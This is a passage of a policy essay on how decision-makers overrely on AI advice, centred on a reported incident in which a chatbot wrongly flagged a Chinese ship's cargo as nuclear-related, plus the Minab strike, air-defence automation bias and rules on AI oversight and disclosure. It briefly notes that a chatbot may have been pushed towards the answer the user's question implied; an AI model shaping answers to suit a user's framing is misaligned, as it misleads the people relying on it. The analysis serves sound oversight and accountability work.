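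6. She sends the families home and keeps the diplomats in place until a review on Friday. At 27%, a full evacuation is too close to call, because a ratio of 1.2 would put the chance at 23%. If needlessly sending families home does only a ninth of the harm of wrongly keeping them there, the threshold for that step is 10%, and either estimate is well above it. Taking a smaller step under uncertainty rests on argument.
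7. She records both estimates and the reason for the change. This also rests on argument, and it will help only if someone reads the record later.

If she had begun by dismissing the system, the staff would instead have asked in step 5 for the best case in favour of the warning. The trust experiment suggests that a pause alone wouldn't have helped.

Nobody has tested the whole sequence. The steps could interfere with one another. For example, a minister who has written down an estimate of 20% might treat every counterargument as proof that she was right. A version with fewer steps would also be easier to keep up in a crisis. Decision-makers could add the reliance certificate when a recommendation affects many lives, though this would require another few dozen queries.

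### Is trust the right thing to calibrate?

Most of these remedies aim to calibrate trust. Benk and Sokol argue that this aim is too narrow for open-ended decisions and hinders better cooperation between people and AI.

They distinguish three levels at which an AI system can help: choosing among known options, selecting a strategy for choosing, and working out the goals, options and criteria. Trust calibration concerns only whether to accept the system's answer at the first level, so it wouldn't have helped their hiker to think of turning back.

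Following advice is also one strategy among several. Benk and Sokol draw on a 1999 list by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit of ways people make hard decisions easier. These include delegating the decision, following a rule or routine, and proceeding in small steps. Relying on an AI recommendation is a form of delegation. A researcher who measures only whether people delegated correctly will miss the cases in which they shouldn't have delegated at all.

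They would prefer people and AI systems to find and debate the uncertainties together throughout a decision. For the embassy, that might mean asking early what the evacuation is meant to achieve, which facts nobody knows, and whether the other side would see it as weakness. The minister might disagree with the system's list of unknowns, and that disagreement could be more useful to her than the system's forecast.

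Moving an AI system from choosing to framing changes what people rely on it for, but someone must still decide how far to rely on it. Suppose a minister is deciding whether to order an evacuation. If the system lists four options and she considers only those, she has relied on the list. If it names the main uncertainties and she stops looking for others, she has relied on it again. When she makes the decision, she must also judge how much weight, if any, to give the system's warning. Errors in framing are also harder to detect than errors in a choice, because there is no correct list of options to check the system's list against.

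Benk and Sokol accept part of this. They object that researchers use calibration as a general-purpose standard without checking whether its assumptions hold, but they don't claim that trust is irrelevant. They also admit that it is hard to persuade people to judge a decision by its process once they have seen the decision turn out badly.

The evidence doesn't yet favour their alternative. Gemini gave better business advice on most measures after asking clarifying questions, which suggests that working on the problem's structure can help. But in the meal-planning experiment, questions that made people reflect on the AI's suggestion didn't significantly improve their accuracy. That task had fixed options and right answers, so it isn't a fair test of a proposal about decisions that have neither. A fairer test would give some planning teams a recommendation and others a system that helps them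 structure the problem, then have outside experts judge the plans without knowing which kind of help each team received.

Their list of strategies is useful even without such a test, because some of the strategies reduce how much depends on the AI being right. When the minister sent the families home, she didn't need to know whether the warning's likelihood ratio was 1.2 or 1.5. She still relied on the system, but much less, because she only had to be fairly sure that the ratio wasn't far below 1.

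## How advice becomes authority inside an organisation

The minister with the embassy knew that the warning she received came from an AI system, and her staff could look up the reports behind it. But in a large organisation, an AI system's answer may pass through several people before it reaches someone who can act on it. By then it may look like the organisation's own finding, and the person in charge may defer to it without knowing that it came from an AI system.

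### The Chinese cargo ship

This seems to have happened during the US war with Iran. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, 18 September), Lillis and Cohen (2026) wrote that a false intelligence report circulated across the US military in the spring. It described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to intercept the ship.

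Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* retells CNN's account. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest (its cargo list) from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely, found the mistake and called off the operation.

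All of this comes from people CNN didn't name. The Pentagon and the Pacific command didn't answer CNN's questions. An official later told The Daily Beast, for *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, that the department doesn't comment on specific intelligence reports and "remains committed to the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs", which neither confirms nor denies the story. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion, although The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* is probably right that a boarding would have caused a serious diplomatic incident.

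Nobody has identified the chatbot either. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* suggests it may have been GenAI.mil, but that seems unlikely because the platform handles only unclassified work and the chatbot apparently had access to secret intelligence. However, The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst fed the secret material to the chatbot, in which case it could have been almost any product.

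Nearly all of the many articles about the incident repeat CNN, so they add little evidence. Some details changed in the retelling. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* attributes the boarding preparations to four sources, while Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* attributes them to two. In the Indian Express version, "more experienced analysts" caught the error, but the other accounts mention only officials. A reader who saw just one of these articles couldn't tell which details came from CNN.

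### What each handover lost

The intelligence report lost information in much the same way. Nobody has published it, so what follows is partly inference from CNN's description.

The first handover was from the manifest to the chatbot. A manifest records what a shipper declared, perhaps "valves" or "steel tubes", and intelligence about a manifest is a step further from the cargo. This handover can lose the exact wording and any doubts held by the people who collected it. The analyst could have recovered both by reading the cargo entry and asking the office in Hawaii how it had obtained the entry. If the analyst asked whether the cargo could be nuclear-related, the question may also have pushed the chatbot towards yes, as users' stated preferences did in Allen and Peterson's hospital experiment. Saving the question with the answer would let a colleague check for this.

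Next, the chatbot merged its sources into a conclusion. A reader might not be able to tell whether the word "nuclear" came from an intercepted call, a trade website or the model's own guess, although these deserve very different weights. The reader may even mistake a guess for secret intelligence if it appears beside secret material. The analyst could have asked for a document supporting each claim and opened it. A specialist could then have considered what else fitted the description, since many parts with nuclear uses also have ordinary industrial ones.

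The third handover was from the chatbot's answer to the standard report. People reading a chat window can see that the words are a chatbot's, but the report's format no longer showed this. Ynetnews points out that military decision-makers are used to treating documents in this format as reliable. A line at the top could have stated that a chatbot had identified the cargo and who, if anyone, had checked. US standards for intelligence reports already require similar information about other sources.

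The report then went to many readers, who may never have met its author. A headquarters that receives one report by three routes may also mistake it for three reports. The headquarters could have phoned the analyst to find out how many sources there were. It should also have asked for an independent source, because nuclear components are so rare in ordinary trade that even good evidence may leave the claim improbable, as with the coastguard's flagged cargoes.

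Finally, the commanders turned their belief into orders to aircrews and boarding teams, who were in no position to question it. Cancelling an operation also gets harder as more people work on it. A commander could require stronger evidence for each larger step. She might have a ship followed on the basis of one report, but send a boarding team only after someone has read the underlying intelligence.

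Officials did eventually re-examine the intelligence, which counts in the military's favour, but the published accounts don't explain why. The military may always do this before boarding a foreign ship, in which case it had a safeguard that worked, though late, or it may have been lucky that one officer was curious.

People can also make this mistake without AI. In 1993, the United States accused the Chinese freighter Yinhe of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed the ship for weeks before an inspection in a Saudi port found no such ingredients. The error caused lasting resentment in China, but the delay at least left time for an inspection.

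### When a good format stops being evidence

Commanders have had a sensible reason to trust a properly formatted report. Writing one used to take an analyst some time, so the finished report was evidence that someone had thought about its contents. An LLM can produce a report in the same format in seconds, whether or not anyone has thought about what it says.

Suppose analysts have checked four-fifths of the reports a commander receives, and 90% of these are right. The other fifth are unchecked chatbot answers in the same format, of which 60% are right. (These numbers are invented.) Overall, 84% of the reports are right. If the commander acts whenever she is at least 80% sure, and can't tell the two kinds apart, she will act on all of them. If she could see which reports were unchecked, she would send those back and act on the rest.

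The label "AI-assisted" wouldn't help her much, because analysts also use AI to correct grammar. She needs to know whether AI drew the conclusion or only tidied the sentences. In the ship incident it did both, and the tidying made it harder to see that AI had drawn the conclusion.

### Options that disappear early

The false report also shifted the military's attention from what was on board to how to stop the ship. Each officer could still object, but an officer whose job is to plan a boarding will probably object to flaws in the plan rather than question whether the ship needs boarding.

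Software can narrow the choice further. Suppose a system ranks 1,000 possible targets and shows an officer the top 50. She studies them carefully and rejects five, but the software has already ruled out the other 950, and nobody reviews those. She may catch a harmless site that was ranked too high, provided that the information she needs is on the screen, but she won't see a missile launcher that was ranked 51st.

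A commander's right to reject every option the software offers may give her less control than it appears to. The "None of the above" test in the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark suggested that a list can leave out the option an adviser would have proposed. To guard against this, her staff could review a random sample of what the software left out, and always ask what she could do if she accepted none of its options. Both checks take time, which is a problem for a system like the Pentagon's Agent Network, whose selling point is producing options within seconds.

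### Tempo and volume

The Defense Department had made speed official policy before the ship incident. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched a strategy to give the department's three million personnel AI models "at all classification levels", and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Some barriers are pointless, but others, such as requiring a second analyst's signature, can catch mistakes. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools and safety standards, with no single standard for verifying the tools' output.

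According to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, some older intelligence officials who spoke to CNN, including people who broadly support military AI, felt that AI had put analysts under pressure to produce and share reports faster. Several sources thought that younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny, though this is only the opinion of older colleagues. The evidence about haste is better, since Shaw and Nave's experiments found that people in a hurry were less likely to correct a faulty chatbot's answers.

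More reports can weaken checking even if reviewers don't rush. Suppose an office writes 20 reports a day, and one in 20 contains a serious error. Its reviewers check all 20 and catch 80% of the errors. AI then triples the number of reports to 60 a day, but the reviewers can still check only 20.

| | Before AI | With AI | With AI and half the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a day | 20 | 60 | 60 |
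| Sound reports | 19 | 57 | 58.5 |
| Reports with a serious error | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Reports the reviewers check | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Errors that get through | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

Output has tripled, but 11 times as many errors get through because two-thirds of the reports go out unchecked. Even if AI halved the error rate in the drafts, more than five times as many errors would get through as before, and a manager who measured only the quality of the drafts would report an improvement.

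The office also produces 38 or more extra sound reports a day, and some of them may prevent a disaster, so returning to 20 reports a day would be a mistake. A better remedy is for reviewers to start with the reports that could lead someone to use force, instead of choosing at random. They should have checked the report of nuclear components on a Chinese ship first. With this change, most of the errors that get through will be in reports that do little harm.

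### The strike on the school in Minab

In a far deadlier case from the same war, a US missile strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It is much harder to tell what targeting software such as the Maven Smart System contributed to this strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, put the deaths at more than 150 and wrote that critics were quick to blame AI.

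Two news reports gave some basis for suspecting that AI selected the school, but neither shows that it did. Air Force Times, relying on the Washington Post, reported that software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours of the campaign, while US forces hit more than 1,000 targets. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* reported, citing two sources, that the attack on Iran involved Claude, although the Pentagon hadn't said exactly how.

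Most reporting on the cause concerns old or overlooked information. People who had heard the preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had created coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information that didn't show the school. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the military missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school. Both accounts could be true if someone wrote the note but it never reached the target file. The remedies differ, though, because outdated records need updating, while an unread note needs a system that shows it to the person approving the strike.

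Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed humans rather than AI. Most of them were also unnamed, and some may have had an interest in defending the technology. These accounts don't establish whether AI nominated the school as a target. Even if it didn't, software could have contributed by increasing the number of targets that people had to check.

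A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If checking each target takes half an hour, checking a thousand takes 500 hours, or about 21 people working at any given moment for a full day. Militaries prepare many of their targets before a war starts, so this doesn't show that anyone had only 86 seconds to check the school. But preparing targets early gives the information longer to go out of date.

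### Who is left to check

Even with enough time, an organisation needs people who know how to check the advice it receives. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had declined as a career field over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. The Decoder reports that he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs as early as 2017.

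AI therefore didn't cause the shortage of targeting specialists, though it may make the shortage easier to tolerate and so harder to fix. A headquarters with too few specialists has good reason to buy software that does part of their work. Once the software is in place, the headquarters looks fully staffed if judged by the number of targets it produces, and the shortage becomes obvious only when somebody has to decide whether a target is wrong.

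Staff cuts can have the same effect. The nine officers who used GenAI.mil to write an operations order did the work of a much larger staff. But a larger staff also includes someone who remembers why the order avoids a certain bridge. Before an organisation cuts its staff to the number needed to write an order with AI, it should work out how many people it needs to find the order's errors.

The loss may be worse ten years later. Junior analysts become senior ones partly by doing the tedious work that AI now does, such as reading manifests. Defense One (2026) quotes a warning that AI tools can discourage experienced analysts from following the hunches that help them find rare exceptions. Nobody has measured either effect over a whole career, and some analysts may learn faster with an AI tutor. But an organisation can maintain the skill at little expense by having people do some of the work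 without AI, just as airlines have pilots practise flying by hand.

### Patriot and Aegis

Armies and navies have long experience of fast automated advice in air defence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a report by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the US Army's Patriot system with the US Navy's Aegis. Both systems track aircraft and missiles, help crews classify them, and can fire with very little human involvement, but the two services gave their operators different roles.

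Patriot crews mainly supervised a system that ran largely by itself. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that the Army had trained the crews to trust the software. Aegis crews had a more active role. The captain decides how much to automate, and the crew sets rules in advance for what the system may do and adjusts them as the situation changes. Setting the rules gives a crew practice in thinking about when the system would be wrong.

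During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The system had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery's crew fired because they believed they were under attack. A British board of inquiry found that the crew's training had concentrated on recognising generic threats, not on identifying false alarms. Later in the invasion, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had been tracking his plane, and a Patriot battery then shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot.

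The crew had the right to decide, but they had to overrule a computer at short notice, when waiting might have killed them, and nobody had taught them to recognise its mistakes. An intelligence analyst has more time, but may have had even less practice recognising the errors of a tool introduced last year.

The comparison doesn't prove that the Navy's approach is safer. Patriot crews also defend against ballistic missiles, which leave very little time for thought, and the sky over Iraq was crowded with friendly aircraft. Aegis crews have also shot down aircraft by mistake, including the Iranian airliner hit by the USS Vincennes. In December 2024, the month after CSET published its report, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, although both aviators survived. Kahn and colleagues conclude that doctrine and training can reduce automation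 bias, but that mishaps remain possible, especially under stress.

An organisation that buys an AI system should decide what its users are supposed to do before deciding how fast the system should run. "A human reviews the output" is too vague a description of their role, because it covers both a Patriot operator watching a screen and an Aegis captain changing the system's rules.

### Blame for the last human

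After an accident, people look for the last person who could have prevented it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming this person, who had only limited control over an automated system, protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. They made serious mistakes, but they also had to take over suddenly in confusing conditions, and automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude. Blaming only the pilots gives no reason to change the automation or the training.

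Blame for a chatbot's mistake can quickly shift to a person. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP article in The Straits Times, attributes the mistake about the cargo to the chatbot, but its one-line summary attributes it to the analyst.

The summary has some basis, since the analyst sent the report and could probably have looked at the intelligence on the manifest first. According to The Maritime Executive, companies using AI emphasise that whoever delivers a piece of work remains accountable for it. This is a good rule, because an analyst who could blame the chatbot would have little reason to check it. Elish's idea would be harmful if every careless person could use it as an excuse.

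A person blamed for an error is a scapegoat if they had no realistic chance of catching it. They would have needed the right information, enough time and skill, and the power to stop what was happening. The analyst apparently had the information, but nobody outside the military knows how much time or training they had. The commanders had the power, but may have had no sign that a chatbot had identified the cargo. If CNN's sources are right that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, senior officials had a warning and the power to set a common standard. Punishing only the analyst would leave the next one working under the same conditions.

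The same applies to the claim that humans, not AI, were to blame for Minab. The officer who approved the target may be to blame, but so is whoever decided how many targets to strike in a day and how many people would check them.

Blaming only the last person to approve a decision can also make people worse at judging when to rely on AI advice. An analyst who expects punishment for following bad advice, but not for ignoring good advice, will ignore too much advice. If the rule requires only a signature, people will sign without checking the advice. An organisation can reduce both problems by investigating missed warnings as seriously as false ones.

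### The case for speed

Missed warnings are easy to forget because they rarely make as vivid a story as the Chinese ship. If an analyst takes two days to read documents that reveal an attack planned for tomorrow, the careful reading comes too late to help. Officials also argue that a slower United States could fall behind China in a war.

There is some evidence that AI has helped. Fortune (2024) described a 2019 operation called Sable Spear, in which a contractor, Rhombus Power, used generative AI to summarise evidence for potential criminal cases and saved US agencies many hours of work. Brian Drake, then the Defense Intelligence Agency's director of AI, said the work would have been impossible without AI. Rhombus later predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, with 80% certainty. If that is accurate, the warning left time to move people and supplies. But it is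 one successful forecast, and its value depends on how often the system also warned of invasions that never came.

Minab may also be an argument for speed. If the cause was outdated intelligence, as CNN's sources said, then somebody was too slow to update a file. Software that compared old target records with recent satellite images could have flagged the change at the site. It would make little sense to respond by having fewer people check more files by hand.

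Delay does far more harm in some decisions than in others, so a single policy on how quickly to act makes little sense. Suppose one in ten reports used to justify boarding a ship is wrong, and an hour's check would catch 80% of the errors. The check prevents a mistaken boarding in 8% of cases and delays a justified one in 90%. It is worth doing if a mistaken boarding is more than about 11 times as bad as boarding the right ship an hour late (0.9 / 0.08 ≈ 11). A Patriot crew that waited an hour to identify an incoming missile would be dead. A cargo ship at 15 knots covers about 28 kilometres in that time, so unless the ship in this case was about to reach port, the military could have read the manifest first and boarded it later that day.

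## Rules for testing, disclosure and responsibility

A commander who wants an hour to read a manifest can get it more easily if a rule requires the check. Governments have rules on testing AI, overseeing it and citing sources, but wrote most of them for other systems or decisions. Five documents come close to covering strategic advice. The EU AI Act, a 2024 law, sets special duties for AI uses that it classes as high-risk. Directive 3000.09 is the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons. The department's AI Acceleration Strategy dates from January 2026, and President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security, that June. Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets standards for analysis by US intelligence agencies.

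| Rule | Whom it binds | Before use | During use | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Suppliers and users of high-risk AI in the EU, except for military purposes | Design that allows oversight, trained overseers | Monitoring, logs, power to override | Names automation bias |
| Directive 3000.09 | US Defense Department, for weapons | Realistic tests, senior approval for most autonomous weapons | Trained operators, new tests after major changes | Indirectly, through training in a system's limits |
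| AI Acceleration Strategy | US Defense Department | Fast access to new models | Wide experimentation | Hardly at all |
| NSPM-11 | US national security agencies | Standard testing methods, which agencies had to draw up | Training in AI's limits, yearly policy reviews | Indirectly, through training |
| Directive 203 | US intelligence agencies | Nothing about tools | Sources, uncertainty and assumptions in each report | Covers weak sources, but not machines in particular |

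### The EU AI Act

Only the EU law refers to automation bias by name. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations to human decision-makers. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

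These duties don't apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them in July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 2 exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Act wouldn't have covered the cargo ship report even if a European analyst had written it. The Act also hardly applies to business strategy, because most of the listed uses are repeated decisions about individuals, such as whom to hire or who gets a loan. A board that asks a chatbot whether to enter the Polish market has no duties under Articles 14 and 26. The coastguard's cargo tool probably isn't covered either, because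 the entries on border control concern people and not goods. The Act therefore regulates AI advice most closely where organisations make many similar decisions and can learn from their mistakes.

Even for those decisions, Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the overseer catches. It prescribes a specific check only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each would catch 80% of false matches and they work independently, 4% get past both, but this rises to 20% if the second person simply trusts the first.

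If similar duties had bound US Special Operations Command, the analyst would have had some training and the power to reject the chatbot's answer. But the commanders saw a report, not the chatbot's output, and neither article requires an overseer to tell the next reader what the AI did. The duties would probably have helped catch the error only if the training had made the analyst more careful.

### Weapons and decision aids

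The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems* (DoDD 3000.09, 2023) has much stricter testing rules. The military must test these weapons in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. Hardly any of the tests of AI advice described earlier did this. With some exceptions, such as systems that defend a base against incoming missiles, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before units receive it. They must review it again if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Commanders and operators must also learn the system's limits, including how an enemy might exploit them.

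None of this would have applied to the ship report, because the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", and a chatbot that reads manifests is not a weapon system.

The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that find, cue or prioritise targets but leave the selection to an operator. Targeting software built into such a weapon falls under the testing rules, though it doesn't need the senior approval. It is less clear whether the rules cover a separate program that sends a headquarters a ranked list of targets.

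CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that people still read the directive as a rule about drones and munitions, and that it should also cover the software that directs them. It proposes defining an autonomous weapon as any agent, including software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That would still exclude a system that only recommends. But the paper adds that its definition would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which might include the chatbot in the ship case. Only this second version would make the directive a rule about advice. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also calls for updated definitions.

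The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March that the department had last updated the directive in January 2023. NSPM-11 then required a new version within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

### Speed as policy

The Acceleration Strategy mainly aims to get AI to people quickly. Defense Secretary Hegseth's memorandum calls for an "AI-first" force and directs the department to deploy the newest models within 30 days of public release. It also sets up a board that can waive internal requirements not set by law. It accepts some risk from imperfect AI on the grounds that moving too slowly would be worse. That trade-off may well be right for drafting memos, but the memorandum doesn't separate such uses from ones that could start a conflict with China.

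The strategy would not have caught the ship error, and it may have made the error more likely by encouraging analysts to use AI quickly. That effect is hard to show, because analysts with access to a chatbot might have used it anyway.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also favours fast adoption but requires some safeguards. Agencies had until early September to issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems. They had until early October to submit standard testing methods for review and set up a training curriculum that covers AI's limitations. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift from prioritising governance to prioritising speed. EPIC, a privacy group, objects that the memorandum gives agencies little information on how to protect people's rights.

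The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for obligations such as protecting civil liberties and conducting surveillance lawfully. The passage doesn't deal with a commander who acts on bad advice about a ship.

NSPM-11 also repealed a rule that closely fits the ship case. A framework published with President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject, NSM-25, prohibited agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless they warned readers of this. The rule was apparently still in force when the false report circulated in the spring, because Trump did not repeal NSM-25 "and associated guidance" until 5 June.

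If the analyst had followed the rule, someone would probably have checked the cargo sooner. Perhaps nobody told the analyst about it. The word "solely" also left a loophole, because the analyst had chosen the question and sent out the report, and so could have argued that the analysis was partly human. A replacement should be based on whether a person independently confirmed the main conclusion, which is harder to claim without having done it.

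### Sources and stated confidence

The 2015 version of Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain their uncertainty, and separate the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgements. They must also consider alternatives. A companion, Directive 206, requires them to cite their sources. Each agency must evaluate samples of its work against the standards.

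The directive gives words of probability a fixed meaning. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%, so a commander who needs to be at least 80% sure before boarding a ship shouldn't board when the estimate is only "likely". Confidence is a separate rating of how good the basis for the estimate is. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and have little confidence in a 90% estimate that rests on one informant. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers tend to confuse them.

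A chatbot can imitate phrases like "we assess with moderate confidence" as easily as it imitates the report format. A reviewer who checks only for such phrases will approve the report even if the sources don't support them, so the standards work only if someone compares the phrases with the sources.

The analyst would probably have caught the ship error by applying Directive 203 conscientiously. Describing the source of the nuclear claim would have meant finding a document that supported it, and there may have been none. But the directive binds intelligence agencies, and Special Operations Command is a military command, although military analysts learn similar standards. The directive also applies to finished analysis rather than raw intelligence reports, and CNN's description doesn't show which the report was.

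The directive dates from 2015 and doesn't mention chatbots. AI tools can make it easier to check sources. In 2024 Fortune reported that thousands of analysts used Osiris, a CIA system that writes annotated summaries of open-source material. Annotations help if they lead to the original document and the analyst opens it.

### Labels that show what the AI did

The Pentagon already has a disclosure rule for AI-generated code. The instruction, which took effect on 8 September, treats such code as "unverified input", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change that affects security or safety. Teams must record which models and versions they used, and developers remain fully accountable for the code.

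A similar rule for intelligence reports would have required the analyst to treat the chatbot's identification of the cargo as unverified. Nobody has publicly adopted such a rule. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) proposes a narrower one, under which US leaders would require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options. Shanahan worries that AI in ordinary intelligence systems could shape a nuclear decision without the leader knowing. The ship report reached commanders in much the same way.

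A label reading only "AI-assisted" would appear on too many reports to be useful. Suppose AI contributes to 90 of every 100 reports, but only five of them have a main conclusion that AI drew without anyone opening the sources. A commander can't send back 90 reports, so she'll soon ignore the label. If it marked only those five, she could send them back.

In the ship case, a label saying that nobody had checked the chatbot's claim against the manifest would probably have led officials to catch the error, since they found it once they looked closely at the report. The label would have failed if the analyst had wrongly claimed to have checked, or if someone had dropped it while copying the finding into a briefing. The headquarters could reduce the second risk by attaching the label to the claim, so that the two are copied together.

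Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. They don't have to if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This exemption is reasonable for a newspaper with good editors, but it also lets an organisation drop the label after a careless review that leaves errors in the text.

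Labels could also make people rely on AI too little, as the algorithm aversion of the Israeli military personnel suggests. If commanders discount every labelled warning, they will ignore some sound ones. Listing what a person has confirmed alongside the label gives commanders a better reason to believe the report.

### Approval for named tasks, and retesting

An organisation could approve an AI tool only for tasks it has tested the tool on. The Defense Department has accepted this idea in principle since 2020. Its ethical principles, which Directive 3000.09 repeats, call for AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses. A chatbot open to three million people has almost unlimited uses, so nobody can test them all.

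In the ship case, the command might have approved the chatbot for translating manifests and correcting grammar, but not for identifying weapons components. That rule would have prevented the error if the analyst had followed it or the software had refused the question. But these tasks are hard to separate, because an analyst who asks for a summary of "anything of concern" in a manifest will get a judgement about what is concerning. It may be easier to limit what people can do with the answer, for example by requiring a specialist to confirm any AI-derived identification before it enters a report.

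Approval also has to expire when the tool changes. Companies often replace their commercial models, and a former official told CNN, according to Hindustan Times, that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff". An update that improves a model's average score can still make it worse at a particular task.

Small tests won't reliably show whether one model is more accurate than another. On 60 questions, a model that is right 95% of the time makes three errors on average, and one that is right 90% of the time makes six. But the better model will make six or more errors about 8% of the time by chance. A command that has 30 days to deploy each new model therefore needs a large set of test cases ready in advance, including some with misleading evidence. Running the old and new models on the same cases makes it easier to see what has changed.

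Retesting wouldn't have caught the ship error unless the test cases had included ambiguous cargo. The tool might have passed, since a model that misidentifies one cargo in a hundred can easily get ten test cases right.

The CSET report on air defence by Kahn and colleagues recommends that users meet a standard of understanding before they operate a system, that designers keep interfaces consistent, and that organisations regularly review whether their policies still fit what the system can do. For the ship, a standard that required the analyst to find planted errors in a chatbot's answer would have helped more than one that required only watching a video. Consistent design would have worked against the command, because the familiar report format helped hide the chatbot's role.

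### Reporting incidents

One of CNN's sources said the ship case was not isolated, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026). Incident reporting can help people catch an error only after someone has reported a similar one. If analysts elsewhere had already caught chatbots inventing weapons cargo, they could have warned Special Operations Command in time by filing an incident report.

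Existing and proposed rules would mostly not cover a near miss like this one. The EU Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but it defines these as incidents that have caused harm, such as a death or serious damage to property. NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" as dealing with degraded performance or data loss, which may not include a wrong answer from a chatbot that is working normally. It also never uses the term to impose a duty.

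The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. This rule wouldn't cover a chatbot that writes reports. The bill would also forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", which it doesn't define. It had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it.

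A useful rule would ask for reports of when someone acted, or nearly acted, on a wrong AI answer, and of when someone ignored a right one. Without the second kind of report, the record will only support more caution. Analysts are unlikely to report their own mistakes if they expect punishment. Aviation has long dealt with this by letting pilots report many errors confidentially, with some protection from penalties.

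### Lin's principles for nuclear uses

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) proposes five principles. Humans remain the most important part of nuclear command. A country should judge the risks of AI together with its forces and plans, because a false alarm is more dangerous if the country intends to launch its missiles before incoming ones land. It shouldn't count on agreements with rivals to limit AI, since nobody could verify them. It can instead limit its own risky uses of AI. And AI can strengthen human control, for instance by helping to screen the people who have access to the weapons.

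Lin also explains why "a human in the loop" is too weak a requirement. If software processes all the satellite and radar data and gives a president a confident recommendation, a human is in the loop because the president decides, but the president has no information apart from what the software provides. In November 1979, someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into an operational US warning computer, which showed what looked like a Soviet attack. Lin thinks an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real, because a realistic tape imitates the data sensors would produce in a real attack. Only someone who looked beyond that data could have recognised the error.

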